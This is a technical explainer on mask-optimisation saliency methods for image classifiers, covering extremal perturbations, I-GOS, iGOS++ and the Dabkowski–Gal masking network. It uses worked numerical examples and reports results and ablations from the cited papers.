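Even a perfect search would leave a question about the objective itself. Consider an image with four patches, a, b, c and d. The class score is 0.9 on the intact image, 0.3 without a, 0.8 without b and 0.05 without both. Patches c and d make no difference. The deletion objective adds λ to the score for every patch removed:

| Patches removed | Class score | Total with λ = 0.1 | Total with λ = 0.3 |
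|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| a | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| a and b | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Also removing c or d would only add to the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the best region is {a, b}. With λ = 0.3, it is {a}. The answer changes at λ = 0.25, where the penalty for removing b equals the drop in score it causes. Above λ = 0.6, the best choice is to remove nothing. The classifier and the image are the same in every case, so "the smallest region whose removal destroys the decision" has no fixed meaning until someone sets λ. A reader cannot tell from the heatmap alone which of these answers it shows.

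Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, criticise the earlier method for weighting the class score, the size of the mask and its smoothness against one another, because these are different kinds of quantity with no natural way to convert between them. Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare the results.

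### Extremal perturbations

Their alternative is to fix the size of the region first. For a chosen fraction a of the image's N pixels, they look for the mask that solves

maximise f(m) over smooth masks with Σᵤ m(u) = a · N

This is the preservation version. The deletion version looks for the region whose removal lowers the score most, and a third version combines the two. The method repeats the search for several region sizes and reports the smallest size at which the best score reaches a threshold. The resulting mask is called an extremal perturbation.

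In the four-patch example, the best single patch to keep is a, which preserves a score of 0.8, and the best pair is {a, b}, which preserves the full 0.9. A threshold of 0.7 therefore gives {a}, and a threshold of 0.85 gives {a, b}. The smallest region still depends on the threshold someone chooses. The method is an improvement because a reader can understand and test "the smallest region that keeps the score at 0.85 or more", unlike "the best region at λ = 0.3".

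Fixing the size can also find regions that no penalty would select. Suppose the lowest scores achievable by removing no patches, one patch and two patches are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05. For one patch to be the best choice, λ would have to be below 0.3 to beat removing nothing and above 0.55 to beat removing two. No value satisfies both, so the penalty method would go from removing nothing to removing two patches. A search with the size fixed at one patch would still find the best single patch.

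Gradient descent needs mask values that can vary between 0 and 1, so limiting their sum is not enough. Four values of 0.5 add up to 2, just as two ones and two zeros do, but they fade the whole picture instead of selecting half of it. To solve this, Fong and colleagues sort the mask values from smallest to largest and compare them with a list that has the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones. The area loss is the sum of the squared differences.

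For example, suppose the mask values are 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and the target is to keep half the image. The sorted values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the target list is 0, 0, 1, 1. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22. Its gradient pushes the two largest values towards 1 and the two smallest towards 0, wherever they are in the image. A mask with all four values at 0.5 has a loss of 1, so the area loss enforces the target size and also makes the mask clearly keep or remove each part. The area loss has its own weight, but Fong and colleagues make it as large as the computation can handle and expect its exact value to have little influence on the mask.

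Smoothness needs a different solution too. Ordinary smoothing replaces each mask value with a weighted average of its surroundings. If a single 1 has zeros on both sides and the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the 1 becomes 0.5, and the area loss can no longer get the clear values it requires. Fong and colleagues replace the average with a maximum. If m̄ is the mask before smoothing and k is a bump with height 1 at its centre, then

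m(u) = max over v of k(u − v) · m̄(v)

With a bump of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, the same single 1 becomes 0.5, 1, 0.5, so the mask keeps its peak and slopes down on either side. Fong and colleagues prove that a value of 1 always remains 1 under this operation, and that the finished mask never changes more steeply than the bump does. The mask therefore cannot contain thin swirls, and there is no total variation penalty to tune.

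One practical problem remains. A maximum depends on only one of its inputs, so at each pixel just one value of m̄ would receive a gradient. They therefore use a smooth maximum, a weighted average whose weights grow exponentially with the values:

smax(f) = Σᵥ f(v) · exp(f(v)/T) / Σᵥ exp(f(v)/T)

The smooth maximum approaches the ordinary average as T grows and the true maximum as T nears 0. With their setting of 1/T ≈ 20, the smooth maximum of 1 and 0.9 is about 0.988. This is close to the true maximum, but both inputs still receive some gradient.

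### Does evidence build up steadily?

In their main experiments, Fong and colleagues used the VGG16 network and took the logit as the class score. They searched for masks that keep 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image, starting each time from the whole image and taking 1,600 steps. The threshold was the logit of the intact photograph. At 5%, the mask often kept one telling detail, such as the fretboard of a banjo or an elephant's tusk, and larger masks added more of the object. In a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher logit than the whole photograph did. (Reaching the original logit does not guarantee the original probability.)

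Fong and colleagues then tested whether larger regions always score at least as high as smaller ones. For every ImageNet validation image, they compared the scores of the masks smaller than the one that reached the threshold. The scores rose steadily with size in 98.45% of the images, and they conclude that the network usually integrates evidence monotonically.

The figure supports a narrower conclusion. With the six sizes above, an image that reaches the threshold at 10% has only one smaller mask, at 5%, so there is nothing to compare and the image passes automatically. The test also leaves out masks larger than the one that reaches the threshold, where the score can fall. The porcupine's score must fall at some point, since the whole photograph scores lower than 15% of it.

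More importantly, each mask is the best that the search could find for its size. When the search is allowed a larger mask, it can still avoid pixels that would lower the score, so the best score may rise steadily with size even if many other additions would lower it. The 98.45% is therefore compatible with the photograph in which a few extra pixels changed the classifier's label from ladybug to newt. It shows that one can usually enlarge a good region without lowering the score, but an arbitrary enlargement might still lower it.

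### Does every smaller mask fail?

Fong and colleagues claim that because an extremal perturbation uses the smallest mask that reaches the threshold, any smaller mask must fall short of it. This is a strong claim, because we could then infer from one mask the result of every edit that uses a smaller one.

Running the classifier once confirms that the reported region reaches the threshold. Confirming that no smaller region does is much harder, because the search must have found the best possible mask at every smaller size, and all of those masks must fail. Testing six sizes is not enough, because if 10% fails and 20% succeeds, the true minimum could be 11%. The claim also has to be limited to smooth masks, since an adversarial mask could well reach the threshold with a smaller area.

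The larger problem is that gradient search does not guarantee the best mask even at a single size. For example, an image might have three patches with mask values m₁, m₂ and m₃, and a class score equal to the larger of 0.7 · m₁ and m₂ · m₃. If we may keep two patches, the best choice is patches 2 and 3, with a score of 1. If the search starts with all three mask values at 2/3, the first quantity is about 0.47 and the second about 0.44. Only m₁ then affects the score, so the search raises m₁ to 1. The remaining area is enough for just one of the other patches, and the search stops at a score of 0.7. With a threshold of 0.9, we would wrongly conclude that no two patches are enough.

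The search would solve this case if it began with the whole image kept, as in the experiments of Fong and colleagues, because m₂ · m₃ would be the larger quantity from the start. So the result can depend on where the search begins. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested the original 2017 method on 1,735 ImageNet images and found that changing the number of steps, the blur radius or the random starting mask changed the heatmaps. They also argue that the standard starting circle strongly biases the search towards a certain type of explanation.

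The number of steps mattered most. Changing it made the average insertion score vary 74 times as much as changing the random start did. Some of this variation is expected, because one setting allowed only 10 steps, which is far too few for an ordinary classifier. For classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes, however, the search settled after about 10 steps and the heatmaps were more consistent. This suggests that the instability comes partly from the classifier, whose score changes erratically under small edits, giving the search many places to get stuck. Because different starts can produce different masks, a single run cannot establish that its region is the only small one. The masks may still be equally good, since an image may contain several equally good regions.

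Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, distinguish the smallest decisive region from one that merely has no removable part. Removing segments one at a time, as Zhou and colleagues did, can end at a region with no removable part even though a smaller decisive region exists. Finding the smallest is NP-hard or harder for neural networks, and Bassan and colleagues show that in some settings no efficient method can even guarantee a region within a fixed multiple of the smallest size.

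Much of the difficulty comes from interactions between parts of the input. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies networks whose score is a sum of separate functions. When each function takes only one input feature, the number of checks needed to find the smallest sufficient set is proportional to the number of features. When the functions can combine even a small, fixed number of features, the search needs exponentially many checks in the worst case. Mask searches are used because patches interact, so they cannot avoid this difficulty by assuming that each patch acts alone.

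These results concern worst cases, and most use a stricter definition of sufficiency, under which the decision must hold whatever values replace the rest of the input. With a single baseline, checking a region takes only one run of the classifier. Real photographs may also be easier than the worst case. At low resolution, a beam search, which keeps a short list of the most promising regions and extends each one step at a time, can test how close the gradient methods come to the smallest region. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports such a search on a 7 by 7 grid over 5,000 ImageNet images. The search found regions that preserved at least 90% of the original confidence and were markedly smaller than those obtained from I-GOS heatmaps.

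*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* attributes the gap between I-GOS and beam search to the many local optima where a gradient search can get stuck. That is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of local optima. I-GOS looks for regions whose deletion lowers the score, while the beam search looked directly for regions that preserve it, so I-GOS could have done worse even with a perfect search.

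## What does I-GOS change in the search?

The mask search of Fong and Vedaldi follows the ordinary gradient of its objective. Qi and colleagues found that this usually takes hundreds of steps per image and can stop at a poor local optimum, a mask that no small change improves even though much better masks exist. The search selected a person in a photograph of a yawl (a sailing boat) and the grass in a photograph of an impala, and Qi and colleagues attribute both results to local optima. But the mask on the grass could be correct if the classifier relies on grass, so a better test is whether another search reaches a lower value of the same objective.

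The older search also doesn't use the fact that we know roughly where the class score is lowest, which is unknown in most hard optimisation problems. The baseline image has a class score close to the lowest possible, so a mask of zeros, which replaces the whole photograph with the baseline, nearly minimises the score. That mask is useless as an explanation because it deletes everything, but it gives the search a direction. I-GOS moves from the current mask towards full replacement and relies on the penalties for size and roughness to stop it on the way. Qi and colleagues conjecture that this improves the search, and they test the conjecture in experiments.

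### The steps of the algorithm

I-GOS keeps the form of the earlier deletion objective. It minimises

F(M) = f(M) + λ₁ · Σᵤ (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ · TV(M)

where f(M) is the class score of the image edited with mask M, and TV is the total variation. If the mask has a lower resolution than the photograph, the method enlarges it by interpolating between neighbouring values. The search starts with every mask value at 1 and repeats these steps:

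1. Make S scaled copies of the mask, usually 20. Their values are 1/S, 2/S and so on up to the full values of the current mask, so the first copy replaces nearly everything.
2. Edit the photograph with each copy, adding different random noise to the photograph each time.
3. Differentiate the class score of each edited image with respect to the mask, and average the results:

   A(M) = (1/S) · Σₛ ∂f((s/S) · M)/∂M

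4. Add the ordinary gradients of the two penalties to get the total gradient, T(M).
5. Choose a step size α with a line search.
6. Change the mask to M − α · T(M), and clip its values to stay between 0 and 1.

A line search tries several step sizes and keeps one that lowers the objective enough. The usual test, the Armijo condition, requires the objective to fall by at least a fraction β of the fall that the gradient predicts. In I-GOS this prediction is unreliable, because T(M) combines an averaged gradient with ordinary ones, and moving against it may at first raise the objective. Qi and colleagues therefore put T(M) in place of the true gradient and accept a step if

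F(M − α · T(M)) − F(M) ≤ −α · β · ‖T(M)‖²

with β = 0.0001. The search begins with the largest permitted α and shrinks it by a fixed factor until the step passes. If α reaches its lower limit first, the method takes that smallest step anyway.

### One step with a single mask value

Suppose the mask has only one value, m, which starts at 1, and the class score is min(1, 2.5m). The score stays at 1 until m drops to 0.4, then falls linearly to 0. At m = 1 the ordinary gradient of the score is 0, so ordinary descent follows only the size penalty, which keeps m at 1 even though setting it to 0 would reduce the objective from 1 to λ₁.

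With S = 4, the scaled copies have mask values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and their scores are 0.625, 1, 1 and 1. Only the first copy is on the slope. A small reduction in m reduces that copy's value by a quarter as much, so its derivative is 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625. The other three derivatives are 0, and the average is

(1/4) · (0.25 × 2.5) ≈ 0.156

The size penalty resists at a rate of λ₁, so the mask moves if λ₁ is below 0.156.

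With λ₁ = 0.1, the total gradient is about 0.056. The line search rejects small steps because the size penalty grows as m falls from 1 to 0.4, while the score stays the same. The objective drops below its starting value only when m is below 0.375, which requires a step size α above 11. This is why Qi and colleagues need a large upper limit on α. With a lower limit, the method would have to take its smallest step, which raises the objective slightly. Repeated small steps could still succeed, because the averaged gradient grows as more copies reach the slope. Below m = 0.4, all four contribute and the averaged gradient is about 1.56.

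Even with averaging, the search can miss the better mask. With λ₁ = 0.5, deleting the region would still halve the objective, but the averaged gradient, with a magnitude of 0.156, is too small to start the deletion. In this example, ordinary descent misses the better mask whenever λ₁ is below 1, and I-GOS misses it only when λ₁ is between 0.156 and 1.

Plateaus like this one are common when the class score is a softmax probability, which levels off when the classifier is confident. A faded copy that makes the classifier uncertain can therefore give a useful gradient when the intact photograph gives almost none. Qi and colleagues usually use the logit, which doesn't level off in this way. *Diverse Explanations for Object Detectors with Nesterov-Accelerated iGOS++* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2023) defines the class score as a probability.

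### How the averaged gradient differs from integrated gradients

In the first step, the scaled masks produce images on the same straight line from baseline to photograph that integrated gradients uses. But differentiating with respect to the mask introduces an extra factor of s/S, so the copies near the baseline count for less. By completeness, integrated gradients adds up to f(x) − f(b). Leaving aside the noise, and with many copies, the averaged mask gradients at the starting point add up to

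f(x) − (average class score along the line)

In the one-value example, the average score along the line is 0.8, so the total is 0.2 (0.156 when estimated from the four copies). Integrated gradients would give a total of 1. The smaller total affects the search because the penalties keep their full strength.

Repeating the calculation corrects one error of integrated gradients. *IG2* (2024) explains that if a score is the maximum of two features, the smaller feature stays smaller along the whole straight line, so its gradient is zero. The first step of I-GOS has the same problem. For example, if the score is max(m₁, 0.8 · m₂) and both values start at 1, m₁ determines the score in every scaled copy and m₂ gets no gradient. Once m₁ has fallen below 0.8, m₂ gets all of the next averaged gradient, so I-GOS can find both pieces of evidence, as the older search can.

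### Descending on many faded photographs at once

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that combining two types of gradient takes I-GOS outside conventional optimisation. Khorram, Lawson and Li (2021), in *iGOS++*, which extends I-GOS to preservation as well as deletion, offer a simpler reading. The average of several gradients is the gradient of the average, so I-GOS performs ordinary gradient descent on a different objective:

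(1/S) · Σₛ f((s/S) · M) + penalties

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes the same objective by fading the photograph instead of the mask. The two descriptions agree. If we fade the photograph x towards the baseline b with weight w and then apply the mask M, the result is

M · (w · x + (1 − w) · b) + (1 − M) · b = wM · x + (1 − wM) · b

which is the original photograph edited with the mask wM. I-GOS is therefore looking for one small region whose removal lowers the class score on the photograph and on a series of faded versions of it.

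Averaging the score over the photograph and its faded versions slightly changes the objective. Suppose S = 2, and removing a patch leaves the photograph's score at 0.9 but lowers the half-faded version's score from 0.6 to 0.2. The average falls by 0.2. If removing the patch adds a penalty of 0.1, the averaged objective favours removing it, while the original objective favours keeping it. The mask could then include a patch that matters only in faded pictures, which the classifier may never be given in use.

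The original line search gives some protection against this, because a step normally has to lower the objective on the unfaded photograph. Khorram and colleagues changed the line search to measure the decrease over all the scaled copies. In the one-value example with λ₁ = 0.1, even a small step then passes, because the averaged score falls faster than the penalty rises. The new test matches the direction of descent, but it requires running the classifier on S images for every step size tried. Khorram and colleagues give this as the main reason iGOS++ takes 12 to 17 seconds per image, compared with about 1.5 for their faster implementation of I-GOS.

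Nobody has proved that I-GOS converges to the best mask. Qi and colleagues say they cannot prove convergence for a non-convex problem like this one, which can have many local optima. They never saw the search diverge, but it sometimes stopped at a local optimum. The later interpretation of I-GOS in terms of an averaged objective does not solve this, because that objective can have local optima too.

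They do prove a result for quadratic functions. The gradient of a quadratic changes at a constant rate along a straight line, and at the optimum it is zero. If the baseline is the optimum, the gradient at a fraction s/S of the way from the baseline to the current point is s/S times the gradient at the current point. Averaging over the S points gives

((S + 1) / (2S)) · (ordinary gradient)

or 0.525 times the ordinary gradient for S = 20. (This proof averages plain gradients. Differentiating with respect to a scaled mask adds another factor of s/S, which makes the multiple about 0.36 but leaves the direction unchanged.) So on a simple bowl with its lowest point at the baseline, I-GOS moves in the same direction as ordinary descent. The result shows that averaging does no harm to the direction in an easy case. It says little about image classifiers, because a bowl has no poor local optimum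 to escape.

### Does it find better masks?

Qi and colleagues ran I-GOS and the older method on VGG19 with 28 by 28 masks and compared their final objective values, where lower is better.

| λ₁ and λ₂ | I-GOS | 2017 mask method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.2 | 0.2241 | 0.3349 |
| 0.1 and 2 | 0.3739 | 0.4857 |
| 1 and 20 | 0.6098 | 0.6794 |

I-GOS reached values that were 33, 23 and 10% lower. This is much stronger evidence of a better search than the yawl or the impala, because it doesn't require anyone to judge where the mask ought to be. (The size penalty here is presumably an average over the mask. If it were a sum, deleting one cell at λ₁ = 1 would add more than the entire loss in the last row. The weights are therefore not comparable with those in Fong and Vedaldi's paper.)

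Moving from the lightest penalty setting to the heaviest raised the insertion score of I-GOS from 0.542 to 0.570 but lowered the older method's from 0.534 to 0.521. Qi and colleagues therefore used the heaviest setting for I-GOS and the lightest for the older method in their main comparison. The difference in scores fits the one-value example, in which averaging gives the search a pull that can overcome the size penalty even on a plateau.

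However, I-GOS also adds noise and chooses its step sizes differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging. Qi and colleagues tested other parts of the method by removing them one at a time, again on VGG19:

| Version | Deletion, 224 × 224 | Deletion, 28 × 28 | Insertion, 224 × 224 | Insertion, 28 × 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-GOS | 0.0336 | 0.0899 | 0.5246 | 0.5701 |
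| Without total variation | 0.0308 | 0.0841 | 0.3712 | 0.5181 |
| Without noise | 0.0559 | 0.0872 | 0.4194 | 0.5634 |
| Step size always 1 | 0.0393 | 0.0906 | 0.5024 | 0.5403 |

Without the total variation penalty, the deletion score improves slightly but the insertion score gets much worse, especially at high resolution. Adversarial masks would produce this pattern, because they lower the class score efficiently but select pixels that contain too little evidence for the classifier to recognise the object.

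Noise matters mainly at high resolution. In Qi and colleagues' example of a daddy longlegs, the full method highlighted the entire legs. Without noise, the insertion score was lower, and they suggest that the mask may have reduced the classifier's confidence just by breaking each leg. But an adversarial mask like that should still do well on deletion, and without noise the average deletion score at high resolution was also worse, at 0.0559 instead of 0.0336. So noise seems to help the search find better masks as well as discouraging adversarial ones.

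The line search brings a smaller gain. None of the tests replaces the averaged gradient with an ordinary one while keeping the noise and the line search, although this would be the most direct test of the main idea. In these tests the whole method outperforms the older search, but the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from integrated gradients.

### Running time

On ResNet50, with one Nvidia 1080Ti graphics card, I-GOS took 6.07 seconds per image for a mask of 224 by 224 values, and the older mask method took 17.03 seconds. At lower mask resolutions, I-GOS took about 5.6 to 5.7 seconds and the older method about 14 to 15. RISE, which ran the classifier on 8,000 randomly masked copies of each image, took 61.77 seconds. One-step gradient methods took less than a second.

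I-GOS stopped after 13 iterations on average, while the older method could run for up to 500. Comparing these counts exaggerates the saving, because each I-GOS iteration computes about 20 gradients. Thirteen iterations therefore require about 260 gradients, roughly half the older method's maximum, plus the classifier runs for the line search. Fong and Vedaldi's standard setting was 300 steps. If the older search used all 500 steps in the comparison and its time is proportional to the number of steps, 300 steps would take about 10 seconds. I-GOS would still be faster, but by a smaller margin than in the published times.

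The later figure of about 1.5 seconds for I-GOS comes from better code. Khorram and colleagues list it in a table beside the original times for the older mask method and RISE, so the differences in that table reflect both the methods and their programming.

Jiang and colleagues applied iGOS++ to object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. They made the search faster by dropping the line search and using Nesterov accelerated gradient, a form of descent that carries part of each step over into the next. For the detector Mask R-CNN, this reduced the time per image from 115–146 seconds to 62, with almost the same or slightly better deletion and insertion scores. Adam was just as fast but scored worse and tended to leave scattered specks in the heatmaps. But all the versions ran for at most five iterations, which is very few for Adam. Fong and Vedaldi had run it for 300.

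Some mask searches still use ordinary gradients rather than averaged ones. *What Pixels Are Enough?* cites I-GOS as an improvement in optimisation, but its own search runs a standard gradient method for 2,000 iterations.

### Low confidence and wrong predictions

Qi and colleagues report that I-GOS usually works badly when the classifier gives the class a probability below 0.01 or makes a wrong prediction. In their example of a failure, the insertion curve stayed flat until nearly every pixel had been restored, which they interpret as a sign that the mask was adversarial. Khorram and colleagues found the same weakness in iGOS++. This is a serious limitation, because people often want an explanation when a classifier has made a mistake. Qi and colleagues cite malfunctions in areas such as autonomous driving as a reason for making heatmaps.

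XAITK's *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)*, a user guide, attributes the problem to integrating gradients between the photograph and the baseline. The sum given earlier suggests how this could happen. If the class score is a probability of 0.01, the averaged mask gradients at the start cannot add up to more than 0.01. Together they do little to counter the penalties, so the search may respond mainly to a few spots with unusually large gradients, which may not contain real evidence.

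The averaging cannot be the whole cause, though. In another test by Qi and colleagues, very low scores for some objects also greatly affected the older mask search, which does not average gradients. RISE, whose random masks need no gradient, did not seem to be affected, so the weakness may come from using gradients to search for a mask at all.

A wrong prediction may also not depend on any small region. Qi and colleagues ran I-GOS on photographs they had altered with an adversarial attack so that VGG19 mislabelled them. VGG19 gave the wrong label only when almost the entire altered image was visible. The attack had spread faint changes over the whole picture, so the flat insertion curve probably reflects how the classifier reached that label rather than a failure of the search. We cannot tell from a flat curve alone whether the search missed a decisive region or none exists.

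### Mask optimisation also uses gradients

Mask optimisation uses gradients, although papers often contrast it with gradient methods. It takes these gradients with respect to the mask. Unlike gradient methods, it recomputes them on edited images and balances them against a penalty for the size of the region.

The user also has more decisions to make in a mask search. The public code for I-GOS and iGOS++, *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)* by Lawsonty, khorrams and mingqiJ, has settings for both penalty weights, the mask's resolution, the number of scaled copies, the number of iterations, and the choice between line search and Nesterov's method.

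| | Gradient saliency | Integrated gradients | 2017 mask method (deletion) | I-GOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which pixels would change the score most if altered slightly? | How does the difference in score between baseline and photograph divide among the pixels? | Which small, smooth region lowers the score most when replaced? | Which small, smooth region lowers the score most on the photograph and its faded versions? |
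| Gradient evaluations | 1 | 20 to 300 | About 300, one per step | About 260, from 13 steps of 20 |
| Choices left to the user | Logit or probability; how to combine colour channels | Logit or probability; baseline; number of points on the line | Baseline; penalty weights; mask resolution; shifts; starting mask; number and size of steps | Baseline; logit or probability; penalty weights; mask resolution; noise; number of scaled copies; step-size limits; number of steps |
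| Typical failure | Misses evidence where the score has levelled off | Diffuse maps; can give no credit to a feature whose removal matters | Slow; stops at poor local optima; adversarial masks | Adversarial masks, especially at high resolution; low-confidence or wrong predictions |

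## Why must the region also be enough for the decision by itself?

The deletion objective depends only on what the classifier does once the region is removed. Khorram and colleagues show the weakness of this with a photograph of a tiger beetle, an insect with long, thin legs. Covering a few points on each leg can destroy the prediction, because the legs then look disconnected. At a resolution of 224 by 224, I-GOS produced a scattered mask of this kind. When only the 6% of pixels it ranked highest remained visible, the network gave "tiger beetle" a very low probability, because those pixels showed too little of the beetle for the network to recognise it.

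As a simple example of the problem, suppose a leg has ten segments, and a classifier gives "tiger beetle" a probability of 1 if all ten are visible and 0 otherwise. Each segment in the region adds 0.05 to the size penalty.

| Region | Probability without the region, plus penalty | The same, minus the probability of the region alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| One segment | 0.05 | 0.05 |
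| All ten segments | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The middle column is the deletion objective, and a single segment gives the lowest total. The classifier does fail without that segment, but it would also fail without any one of the other nine, and a heatmap of one segment does not show that the classifier needs the whole leg. The last column also rewards a region that is enough by itself. The whole leg has the lowest total there, and it stays the best choice as long as the nine extra segments add less than 1 to the penalty.

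Coarse masks cannot make such fine cuts. Each cell in a 7 by 7 mask covers 32 by 32 pixels of the photograph, so hiding part of a leg also hides much of what surrounds it. On ResNet50, increasing the mask resolution from 7 by 7 to 224 by 224 improved the deletion score of I-GOS from 0.1607 to 0.0420 but worsened its insertion score from 0.6632 to 0.5846.

### One mask that must pass both tests

Dabkowski and Gal had already put both demands into one objective in 2017. Their mask M has the value 1 on the chosen region, so M keeps the region and 1 − M removes it. If p is the softmax probability of the class on the edited image, they minimise

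λ₁ · TV(M) + λ₂ · A(M) − log p(M) + λ₃ · p(1 − M)^λ₄

The first two terms penalise the mask's roughness and its size, measured by its average value A(M). The third adds about 0.1 when the region alone gives the class a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when it gives only 0.01. The fourth penalises any class probability that remains after the region is removed. On ImageNet, λ₃ is 5 and λ₄ is 0.3. With these values, reducing the remaining probability from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the objective by about 0.63. Without the exponent λ₄, the same reduction would lower it by only 0.045, so the objective would only weakly favour masks that remove the last traces of evidence.

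The whole photograph passes both tests perfectly, so the size penalty still has to make the region small. (The published value of λ₂ is 0.001. If A(M) is an average, keeping the whole image adds only 0.001 to the objective, which is too little to matter. A sum over their 56 by 56 mask would add about 3, so the experiments probably used a sum.)

Requiring a region to pass both tests also loses some information. For the two-patch classifiers, the combined objective selects both patches under the max rule and under the min rule, so the mask doesn't show whether either patch is enough alone or both are needed. In the photograph of seals, a combined mask has to cover every seal even though part of one face is enough for the label. To tell these cases apart, one has to run the two tests separately on parts of the region.

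### A network that predicts the mask

Dabkowski and Gal used this objective to train their masking network, which takes a photograph and a class and returns a mask in one pass. At first they always supplied the correct class, and the network learned to ignore it and mark the dominant object. They fixed this by supplying a false class 30% of the time and applying only the size penalty in those cases, which made an empty mask the best one. The trained network then left a cat out of the mask for "desk", and returned no region for "Irish setter" in a picture without one. For "ski" and "bearskin" the mask included a good deal besides the object, and Dabkowski and Gal interpret this extra area as supporting evidence that the classifier needs.

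This training could make the masking network less useful when the classifier is wrong. If a classifier predicts an Irish setter where there is none, we want to see which region caused the error. But the masking network has learned to return nothing for classes that are absent from the picture, whatever the classifier predicts. A search on the individual image doesn't have this problem because it involves no such training.

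Dabkowski and Gal trained the masking network from random weights on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, so it began with no knowledge of objects. The masks still showed recognisable objects, so the method doesn't need a pre-trained model. But the masking network could learn typical object shapes during training, and Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that it may have biases of its own.

They also propose a test of sufficiency that avoids masked edges altogether. They cut out the tightest rectangle around the whole region, resize it and give it to the classifier. If the rectangle has area a, as a fraction of the image, and the classifier gives the class a probability p, the result is

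log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

Lower scores are better. With GoogLeNet, their masks averaged 0.318, close to the 0.284 for boxes people drew around the objects and far below the 1.366 for whole photographs. An adversarial pattern in the mask cannot affect this test directly, because the rectangle contains only original pixels. But the rectangle may contain useful pixels that the mask left out.

### Two masks and their product

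iGOS++ returns to searching on each image separately. Khorram and colleagues found that adding a preservation term to the I-GOS objective did not work as well as searching with two masks, a deletion mask M₁ and an insertion mask M₂. As in I-GOS, both have the value 0 on the chosen region. The final answer is their product, M = M₁ · M₂, and the search minimises

f(M₁) − f(1 − M₂) + f(M) − f(1 − M) + λ₁ · Σᵤ (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ · BTV(M)

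Here f is the network's confidence in the class, apparently the softmax probability. The first term is low when removing the deletion mask's region destroys the prediction. The second is low when the insertion mask's region is enough for the prediction by itself. The third and fourth apply the same two tests to the product of the two masks, and the penalties apply only to this product. BTV is a new version of total variation.

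Because 0 marks the region, the product is 0 wherever either mask is 0, so the final region is the union of the other two. In the beetle example, the deletion mask might mark one segment and the insertion mask all ten, and the product would mark all ten. If adding evidence never lowered the score, this union would pass both tests, since it contains one region whose removal destroys the decision and another that is enough for it. But a real classifier's score sometimes drops when more of the image is shown, as when the prediction changed from ladybug to newt, so the search also has to test the product directly.

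The search averages gradients as I-GOS does, but the insertion terms use a different path. This path starts with only the region visible on the baseline image and gradually restores the rest of the photograph. The region must therefore support the class both by itself and when its surroundings are partly visible.

For the tiger beetle, iGOS++ marked the entire legs. With only the 6% of pixels that iGOS++ ranked highest visible, the network gave the correct class a probability of 99.2%.

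### Smoothness that follows the photograph

Ordinary total variation penalises every change in the mask equally, which is a problem for thin legs because a mask that follows them closely needs many changes. Khorram and colleagues replace it with bilateral total variation:

BTV(M) = Σᵤ exp(−∇x(u)² / σ²) · ‖∇m(u)‖^β

Here ∇x(u) is the difference between neighbouring pixels in the photograph, and ∇m(u) is the corresponding difference in the mask. The exponential is close to 1 where the photograph barely changes, so a change in the mask there receives the full penalty, but it falls close to 0 at an edge in the photograph, where the mask can change with almost no penalty. The penalty therefore encourages a mask to cover the whole of an evenly coloured part and stop at its border.

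The value of σ is very small, at 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.001 between neighbouring pixels leaves 99% of the penalty, 0.01 leaves 37%, and 0.03 leaves about 0.01%. Fur, grass and gravel contain differences of that size almost everywhere, so the penalty would do little to smooth a mask over them.

A further reason for caution is that the term pulls the mask towards outlines in the photograph whether or not the classifier uses them. A mask that neatly traces an insect is therefore weaker evidence of what the classifier uses than it looks. Khorram and colleagues checked that their masks depend on the classifier by training two networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, one with correct labels and one with random labels. The heatmaps for the two networks differed clearly, which would not happen if iGOS++ only traced the picture. The masks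 therefore depend at least partly on the classifier, but the test does not measure how much of a mask's outline comes from the photograph.

### What each part contributes

Khorram and colleagues tested the parts of iGOS++ on ResNet50. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Version | Deletion, 224 × 224 | Deletion, 28 × 28 | Insertion, 224 × 224 | Insertion, 28 × 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
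| I-GOS (deletion only) | 0.0420 | 0.1059 | 0.5846 | 0.5986 |
| Insertion only | 0.0760 | 0.1321 | 0.6192 | 0.7231 |
| Both terms, one mask | 0.0322 | 0.2037 | 0.6175 | 0.5103 |
| iGOS++ without noise | 0.0490 | 0.0904 | 0.5943 | 0.7108 |
| iGOS++ with a fixed step size | 0.0332 | 0.1052 | 0.5695 | 0.7060 |
| iGOS++ without BTV | 0.0245 | 0.0813 | 0.6742 | 0.6825 |
| Full iGOS++ | 0.0328 | 0.0929 | 0.7261 | 0.7284 |

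At 28 by 28, a single mask with the insertion term added did worse on both the deletion and insertion scores than either I-GOS or insertion alone. It scored 0.2037 on deletion and 0.5103 on insertion, compared with 0.0929 and 0.7284 for full iGOS++. At 224 by 224, the single mask beat I-GOS on both scores and matched full iGOS++ on deletion, falling behind it only on insertion. The poor result at 28 by 28 is therefore not general, although Khorram and colleagues describe it that way.

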